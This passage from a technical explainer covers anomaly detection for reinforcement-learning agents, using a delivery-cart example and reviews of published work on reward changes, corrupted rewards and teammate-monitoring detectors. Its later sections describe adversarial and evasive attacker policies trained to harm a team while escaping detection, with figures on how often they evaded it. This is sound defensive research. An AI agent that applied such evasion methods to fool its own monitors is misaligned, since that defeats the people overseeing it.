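However, the log shows only half of the change, because the frozen policy never unloads at metre 7 and so no residual can show that deliveries there now earn 1. If the dispatcher had opened a second bay at metre 7 and kept the old one, every residual would have stayed at zero, even though the cart could make over a third more deliveries in the same time by switching to the new bay, where a round trip takes only 16 steps.

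Delayed confirmations slow detection. If the computer confirms each delivery 100 steps after unloading, the cart makes four more worthless deliveries before the first confirmation fails to arrive. The detector also has to match each confirmation to the right parcel. If the log contains only a daily total, moving the bay at noon cuts that day's total by about half, but a floor that slows the cart could do the same.

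When rewards are noisy, a single zero is no longer conclusive. Suppose the scanner misses 1 correct delivery in 10, independently each time. An alarm after three zeros in a row would detect the moved bay within three deliveries, but it would also give a false alarm every two or three days. Waiting for four zeros reduces false alarms to about one every three and a half weeks and delays detection by at most one delivery.

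### When the agent keeps learning

If the cart keeps learning, the rewards affect its behaviour again. Unloading at metre 10 no longer earns a reward, so the learning algorithm lowers its estimate of that action's value. If the cart still tries random actions, it may eventually discover the reward at metre 7. Its counter then stops reaching 10, and even a detector that has no access to rewards can register the change. But the same detector might also raise an alarm when the cart learns to drive better.

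The grid experiment by Wibowo and colleagues shows this effect of learning. It raised the penalty for each move from 0.0001 to 0.1 and lowered the penalty for a collision from 10 to 1. Avoiding one collision had justified up to 100,000 extra moves, but after the change it justified only 10.

The researchers measured how often the agents reached the goal, which doesn't depend on the reward values. A frozen policy would have kept the same success rate on average, because neither the grid nor its observations had changed. The learning agents' success rates fell. DQN's declined gradually and then partly recovered, A2C's dropped early and stayed lower, and PPO's fell moderately and stayed lower. An operator may therefore detect a changed reward through a learning agent's behaviour, but only after the agent has started to learn from it.

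### Three reasons for a lower reward

A fall in the logged reward can mean that the goal has changed, the reward signal is wrong, or another fault is making the agent perform badly, and each of these needs a different repair.

| Cause | Example for the cart | Logged reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | The dispatcher moves the bay to metre 7 | 0 for each delivery, correctly | Retrain or reprogram the policy |
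| Corrupted reward signal | The scanner fails, but deliveries at metre 10 still count | 0 for each delivery, wrongly | Replace the scanner and leave the policy alone |
| Another fault | A carpet slows the cart | 1 for each delivery, correctly, but there are fewer deliveries | Remove the carpet or accept the delay |

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. The difference between a changed reward and a corrupted signal matters most for an agent that is still learning. A learning cart would stop going to metre 10 because of the zeros, which is right if the bay has moved and wrong if the scanner has failed.

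The cart's log contains the same readings, commands and rewards in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether the recipients still accept parcels at metre 10.

The carpet is easier to distinguish from the other two cases because the reward residual stays at zero. But if the carpet slows the cart equally in both directions, a round trip takes about 42 steps, and the reward per 1,000 steps falls from about 45 to 24. A total-reward monitor would therefore raise an alarm in all three cases, while a transition detector would register only the carpet. Running both would help the technician narrow down the cause.

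### A test for deteriorating rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test that monitors a frozen policy and raises an alarm if its rewards fall, whatever the cause. The test needs only a record of rewards from normal episodes, without a model of the environment or access to the policy.

Rewards within an episode are hard to test with standard methods. In HalfCheetah, they stay correlated over hundreds of steps, and some parts of an episode are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat a whole episode as one list of rewards. From the normal episodes, they estimate the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ of the rewards. They then calculate a weighted sum of the new rewards X:

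s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here 1 is a vector of ones. The test raises an alarm if s falls below a threshold. When the rewards are independent, the formula divides each reward by its variance, so noisy steps count for less.

Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with variances of 1 and 100, and both fall by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.01, falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation. The weighting makes the test about five times as sensitive here.

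Greenberg and Mannor prove that their test detects at least as many cases of deterioration as any other test with the same false alarm rate, provided that the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step. Real rewards often meet neither condition. Greenberg and Mannor propose a second version for falls that affect only part of an episode, which ignores the steps with the least sign of deterioration. A third version runs the second alongside two standard tests.

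Testing repeatedly creates more chances for a false alarm, and the threshold has to allow for this. Greenberg and Mannor draw whole normal episodes at random, join them into long simulated runs and apply the test throughout. They choose a threshold at which the test raises a false alarm in 5% of these runs. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each episode.

### What the reward tests detected

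The experiments used Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking person. Some scenarios changed the reward rule by raising the control cost, the penalty for using force. Others added noise to the actions or altered the dynamics, for instance by changing gravity, mass or the length of the pendulum's pole. Each scenario had 100 test runs.

When nothing changed, the false alarm rates stayed close to the intended 5% per run of 30 or 50 episodes. The new tests detected the higher control cost in every run in all three environments, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a test on the average reward failed to detect the increase even when the cost tripled.

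Of the experiments discussed so far, these control-cost results most clearly measure how well a detector can spot a changed reward, because the change could show up only in the logged rewards.

Weighting also explains why, in some HalfCheetah scenarios, the standard tests did better with 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps each. The later rewards were noisier, and the tests didn't weight rewards optimally to account for this, so they did worse with more data.

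Weighting can also make detection worse. When a longer pole in Pendulum lowered some rewards but slightly raised the ones with the largest weights, the weighted tests performed poorly. Only the version that also ran the standard tests gave reasonable results in every scenario. With a shorter pole, the new tests could detect falls in the heavily weighted rewards even when the average reward rose. An operator might welcome this as an early warning, but one who cares only about total reward would consider it a false alarm.

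An alarm doesn't identify the cause, since higher costs, noisy motors and stronger gravity can all trigger it. The method also needs frequent, accurate rewards and many comparable episodes. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 normal episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. The delivery cart has no natural episodes, so developers would have to define them, perhaps as working days.

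### A new object and altered reward rules

In *Beyond a Single Signal*, Ray (2026) tested a detector called SPECTRE-G2 on a 10 by 10 grid with one object. The detector calculates several scores, such as distance from the training data and disagreement between networks, and uses the best one or two. The agent's reward depended on the type of object and the agent's proximity to it, defined as 1/(1 + distance). In training, the reward was 1.5 times the proximity for object A and −1 times the proximity for object B.

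In one test, Ray introduced a third type of object with its own reward rule. In the other, Ray kept the same objects but changed their reward rules. Object A now gave a reward of 2 if the proximity was above 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, while B gave −2 or −0.1 under the same conditions. The table compares SPECTRE-G2 with a simpler detector that uses Mahalanobis distance in a network's internal features.

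| | New object type | Altered reward rules |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of SPECTRE-G2 | 0.982 | 0.846 |
| AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.843 |
| False alarm rate of SPECTRE-G2 when it catches 95% of anomalies | 4% | 82% |
| False alarm rate of Mahalanobis distance when it catches 95% of anomalies | 7% | 86% |

The score of 0.846 is consistent with the argument about frozen policies. Ray's data come from random moves, which don't depend on the reward. If the detector received only the positions and the proximity, changing the reward rules couldn't change its input, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Either the input included the reward or something calculated from it, or the test data differed in some other way. The result therefore can't show that a detector can identify a changed reward rule without receiving rewards.

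If the reward was part of the input, the altered rules help explain the high false alarm rate. Proximity exceeds 0.5 only when the agent stands on the object's cell, so the unusual rewards of 2 and −2 would be rare. Elsewhere, many new rewards are close to the old ones. For example, the reward nine cells from object B is −0.1 under both rules.

The new-object test changes the object type and the reward rule together, so either change, or both, could explain its high score. Neither test used a trained agent, which would visit some parts of the grid much more often than a randomly moving one.

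### Reward noise during training

In HalfCheetah tests by Gu and colleagues, reported by Wibowo and colleagues, two policies trained with random noise in their rewards achieved higher returns than one trained without it, which might suggest that corrupted rewards are harmless or even useful. The policy trained without noise achieved a return of 5,751. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.10, the return was 6,812, about 18% more. At 0.15, it was 6,351, about 10% more.

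Schott and colleagues list noise in training rewards among the methods for making agents more robust. But Gu and colleagues' experiment does not show whether a detector can see changed rewards in deployment. They removed the noise before testing, so the deployed policies met no reward anomaly, and they used no detector. They also compared different policies, whereas a deployment test would follow a single policy before and after a change.

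Adding the noise in deployment would have had almost no effect on the measured return. A frozen policy would move exactly as before, and over an episode of 1,000 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 would typically change the total by only about 3 points, or roughly 0.05% of 5,751. A detector with access to the rewards might still detect the noise, because the logged rewards would vary more than in training.

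## Changed behaviour of other agents

When the second cart stops giving way at the door, its behaviour has changed, but the motors, the floor and the door still work as they did in training. Researchers disagree about whether to classify this as a change in the first cart's dynamics or as a separate type of anomaly.

### Folding the other agent into the dynamics

Suppose both carts reach the open doorway at the same time, one on each side, and the first cart commands "forward". If the second cart gives way, the first rolls into the doorway with probability 0.98, as it would on any other stretch of floor. If the second cart drives through, the first stays where it is. Let b be the second cart's action, and π_other(b | s) the probability that it chooses b in state s. From the first cart's side, the transition rule averages over that choice:

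p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_other(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

In the example so far, the second cart always gave way in training, so a single refusal would reveal a change. Now suppose that it gave way in 90% of meetings. The first cart then got through with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.882. If the second cart starts to give way in only 50% of meetings, this probability falls to 0.49. This is a change in dynamics for the first cart, because the left side of the equation has changed. On the right side, only the second cart's policy has changed, and p(s′ | s, a, b) is still 0.98 or 0.

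The equation has the same form as the one for actuator faults, with the second cart's action b in place of the executed action. The same difficulty arises if the record leaves out b. A strip of carpet in the doorway could hold up the first cart during meetings just as often as the second cart does. The two causes could be told apart only when the first cart had the doorway to itself, because the carpet would still hold it up.

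Wibowo and colleagues accept both descriptions. None of their five components is another agent, and they write that the class of such a change depends on whether the model takes one agent's perspective or covers all the agents jointly. They also cite a 2019 survey by Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues as an example of research that treats other agents' changing policies as a source of non-stationarity, a term that fits both descriptions.

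Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that some learning algorithms treat an opponent that switches strategies as part of the environment, which is simpler but can reduce performance, while others model the opponent explicitly. Novelty researchers also differ on whether other agents belong to the environment. Balloch counts them as part of it, whereas the SAIL-ON hierarchy has separate levels for other agents, their actions and their goals.

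### Whether other agents need a separate class

The best reason for a separate class is that another agent can respond to the first one's behaviour. If the second cart is still learning, it may discover that the first always waits when the doorway is occupied, and drive through more often. Developers could retrain the first cart to be more assertive, but the second might then adapt again. Retraining works for the carpet because the carpet stays the same however the cart drives over it.

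An agent that knows about a detector can also act to avoid triggering it. The detection rate measured against one opponent may therefore be much higher than the rate against an opponent that has studied the detector.

Other agents can also return to their old behaviour, but this is a weaker reason because other kinds of change can be reversed too. For example, workmen can take up a carpet, and a storm can pass. The possibility of reversal makes it worth keeping the old policy and the old model of normal behaviour, whatever the class of the anomaly.

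As with actuator faults, a separate class would help with repairs, because a technician would know to call the second cart's operator before inspecting the floor. But the monitoring system would again need an independent measurement, because the first cart's proximity sensor can't distinguish the second cart from a shut door.

Even a complete record of another agent's actions may not separate the effects of its choices from those of its surroundings. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) scores such records without access to rewards or a model of the environment. Its program learns from normal behaviour how good each action is in each state and how valuable each state is. The value should tend to rise as an agent approaches its goal. For example, if each step counts as −1 and the program discounts future steps by a factor of 0.9 per step, the value is −2.71 three steps from the goal,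 −1.9 at two steps and −1 at one. A ship that turns away from its usual destination would therefore pass through states of falling value.

A ship might leave its route because the captain has a new destination or because of bad weather. Wang and colleagues put changed goals and unexpected transitions in a single class of anomaly, so an alarm doesn't identify which occurred.

### How many meetings reveal the change

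If the second cart sometimes refused to give way in training, one refusal is weak evidence that its behaviour has changed. A detector has to compare how well the old and new refusal rates explain a series of meetings. After each meeting, it divides the probability of the second cart's action at the new rate by its probability at the old rate. The natural logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence for a change, in nats. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios, the detector can add up the evidence from independent meetings.

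| | New rate 50% | New rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence if the second cart gives way | ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 | ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.12 |
| Evidence if it drives through | ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 | ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 |
| Average per meeting after the change | 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51 | 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.044 |
| Meetings needed for 1,000 to 1, on average evidence | about 14 | about 156 |

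Evidence of a thousand to one is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats. The last row is this figure divided by the average evidence per meeting. If the carts meet 20 times a day, the larger change takes less than a day to establish and the smaller one about eight days.

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. Seven refusals in 14 meetings give a ratio of about 1,280 to 1, but six give only about 140 to 1. The odds that a change has occurred also depend on how likely the operator thought it was beforehand. If the operator had put the odds of a change at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would make them even.

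The calculation also assumes that the detector is set to the correct new rate. Suppose it tests for a drop to 50%, but the second cart gives way in 80% of meetings. The average evidence is 0.8 × (−0.59) + 0.2 × 1.61 = −0.15 nats per meeting. The evidence would usually favour no change, even though the second cart now fails to give way twice as often as before.

A transition detector could be almost as fast for the larger change. If it can recognise a meeting but registers only whether the first cart moved, it compares probabilities of 0.49 and 0.882. This gives 0.46 nats per meeting, so it needs about 15 meetings instead of 14. In this example, recording the second cart's actions hardly speeds up detection and mainly helps to identify the cause.

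However, a detector can miss the changed behaviour if its transition model receives b as an input. The model then predicts the outcome separately for each of the second cart's choices, so every outcome remains as likely as predicted, however often the second cart refuses. To detect the change, the detector has to score b directly or leave it out of the transition model.

### Switches between known strategies

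Mridul and colleagues built a detector for opponents that switch between a few known policies. Their program, OPS-DeMo, stores a bank of these policies and a trained response to each. It assumes that the opponent is following one of them, and keeps a running error for every policy π in the bank:

new error = old error + [1 − π(b | s)] − d, where d = α e_f + (1 − α) e_nf

The term in square brackets is large when the opponent takes an action that π makes unlikely. Because even a normal opponent sometimes does this, the program subtracts an allowance, d. The average error of an opponent that follows π is e_f, and the average error of one that picks each of its actions with equal probability is e_nf. A strictness setting, α, determines the balance between them. The program keeps the running error between zero and a threshold. If the assumed policy's error reaches the threshold, the program switches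 to the policy with the smallest error and uses the response trained for it.

If the second cart normally gives way in 90% of meetings, the error is 0.1 when it gives way and 0.9 when it drives through, so e_f = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With e_nf = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the allowance is 0.212. Before the limits are applied, the running error falls by an average of 0.032 per meeting in normal conditions. It rises by an average of 0.288 per meeting if the cart gives way only half the time, but by only 0.048 if the rate falls to 80%.

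The formula can fail when the second cart changes back. Suppose the bank also contains the policy of giving way half the time, and the program has correctly switched to it. Under this policy, either action gives an error of 0.5, and the allowance is also 0.5, so the running error never changes. If the second cart then returned to giving way in 90% of meetings, the program would never detect it. Comparing likelihoods on the same record would give evidence of a thousand to one after about 19 meetings on average. Mridul and colleagues acknowledge that policies with nearly equal action probabilities are a problem and leave a better method to future work.

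OPS-DeMo was tested on a 10 by 10 grid where two predators had to catch two prey. The "opponent" in this test was a partner, Predator B, which switched its target every 100 steps. Predator A had to work out the current target from B's actions. With OPS-DeMo, Predator A earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode, compared with 60.1 for a single PPO policy trained with a partner that switched targets. The standard deviation fell from 53.0 to 18.8, mainly because the predators more often caught both prey before time ran out.

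These rewards are indirect evidence about detection. The PPO policy used only the current state and had no memory of its partner's actions, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the particular detection formula. Mridul and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate or an average detection delay. Predator B had only two policies, and both were in the bank. If an opponent adopted a policy outside the bank, the program could only choose the closest one in it.

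### Teammates that monitor one another

A detector can do without a bank of alternatives if it learns how a particular teammate normally behaves. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a set of neural networks with memory, one for every teammate. Each network uses the agent's own observations to predict the probability of each action that the teammate might take. The detector then scores the action that the teammate actually takes:

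score = log[p(action taken) / p(most probable action)]

For the second cart, giving way scores 0 and driving through scores ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. Dividing by the highest probability prevents the detector from penalising a teammate for being hard to predict. If two actions were equally likely, either would score 0. The detector averages the scores over a window and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. The second cart's average would be −0.22 in training and −1.1 once it gave way only half the time.

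The tests covered two StarCraft battles, a game in which three agents chase a prey, and a game in which five agents collect food on a grid. In each, an attacker either chose one agent's actions to minimise the team's reward or corrupted that agent's observations. The AUROC was at least 0.96 in seven of the eight combinations of task and attack, and 0.873 in the food game with corrupted observations. These figures are for whole episodes, so they are not comparable with the step-by-step results for the lunar lander.

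In the larger StarCraft battle, which can last 150 steps, the detector took fewer than 10 steps on average to detect attacks that began with the episode, and about 20 or fewer for those that began later. It raised almost no false alarms. In the chase, which lasts 25 steps, detection took a larger share of the episode. The agents' first moves there are hard to predict, so even an attacker's moves score close to zero.

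The attack on observations also shows that an anomaly's class can depend on which agent observes it. The attack is corrupted sensing for the targeted agent but changed behaviour for its teammates, who can detect it only through that agent's actions.

Kazari and colleagues assume that the agents' policies stay fixed after training, so a teammate that kept learning could cause false alarms.

### Continuous actions

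A robot's action may consist of several motor forces, and no detector can list a probability for every combination of them. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore predict a multivariate Gaussian distribution for each teammate's action. The score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action taken and the predicted mean. If the predicted distribution is correct, the score for an action of d numbers has mean −d/2 and variance d/2 in every situation. A detector can therefore monitor the score with a cumulative sum even though the normal actions keep changing.

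The detector uses one sum for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high. The second sum can catch an attacker that always chooses the predicted mean, because its actions would all score 0, which is suspiciously regular for an agent whose actions normally vary.

The table gives the team's average reward and the detector's AUROC in four simulated tasks, with 500 episodes for each attack. The evasive attacker knew the detector's scores and tried to keep them near their normal average. Kazari and colleagues trained two versions of it, with different weights on avoiding detection.

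| Attack on one agent | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | 101.8 | 37.6 | 228.6 |
| Actions chosen to minimise the reward | −107.6 (0.996) | 64.9 (0.993) | 26.7 (0.995) | 83.1 (0.999) |
| Random actions | −75.6 (0.995) | 68.1 (0.843) | 30.4 (0.677) | 202.1 (0.997) |
| Small harmful changes to normal actions | −42.7 (0.674) | 90.4 (0.653) | 34.7 (0.884) | 215.1 (0.581) |
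| Evasive attack, first version | −96.9 (0.929) | 65.1 (0.988) | 27.8 (0.992) | 95.5 (0.907) |
| Evasive attack, second version | −89.6 (0.954) | 69.2 (0.968) | 30.1 (0.912) | 139.3 (0.876) |

The most damaging attack was almost perfectly detectable in every task. However, Kazari and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. In World Comm, random actions lowered the team's score by 7.2 points, about two thirds of the 10.9 points lost to the worst attack, but were detected with an AUROC of only 0.677. They call the 7.2-point loss negligible. In Multiwalker, the small changes did about a third as much damage as the worst attack and were detected with an AUROC of 0.674.

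In some tasks, the detector had to model the numbers in an action jointly. When it treated them as independent, it could miss unusual combinations, and its AUROC for random actions in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

The design also identifies the agent responsible, because each network monitors one teammate. Kazari and colleagues point out that a healthy agent using a single-agent detector could learn that an attack might be under way, but not which teammate was affected. When two agents were compromised at once, their detector identified both with an AUROC of at least 0.983 in the two tasks tested.

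### Failure through ordinary moves

An adversarial policy makes another agent fail through its choice of actions alone. As Kazari and colleagues recount, Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker in a competitive game can fool one agent by controlling the actions of another. Attacks on cooperative teams can have a similar effect. In Pistonball, the worst attack cut the team's reward from 228.6 to 83.1, although the physics stayed the same and nine of the ten agents kept their trained policies.

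An attacker can train such a policy with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, with the aim of minimising the team's reward. Kazari and colleagues note that this is possible because the other agents' policies are fixed, so the attacker can treat them as part of its environment.

In the corridor, the second cart could roll into the doorway whenever the door opened and back out just before it shut. For the first cart, this would resemble the locked door. Its blocked readings would be familiar, and only a detector that tracks waiting time could flag them as unusual. A transition model given both carts' actions would detect nothing, because each of the second cart's movements would be physically ordinary. A model of the second cart's actions could identify the cause if that cart never backed out of the doorway in training.

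An attacker that knows about such a model can try to evade it. Kazari and colleagues (2023) also tested evasive attackers, which were rewarded for harming the team and penalised for actions that the detector scored as abnormal. In StarCraft and the chase, the attacks that were harder to detect also did less damage. In the food game, however, one evasive attack did as much damage as an attack that made no attempt to avoid detection, and the detector caught only about 20% of the affected episodes.

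Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another's actions well, or the task may require such precise cooperation that a small departure causes a large loss. Such a loss could happen with the carts if the delivery bay opened only when both arrived in the same step. The second cart would then ruin every delivery if it waited one extra step on each trip, even though "wait" is one of its most ordinary commands.
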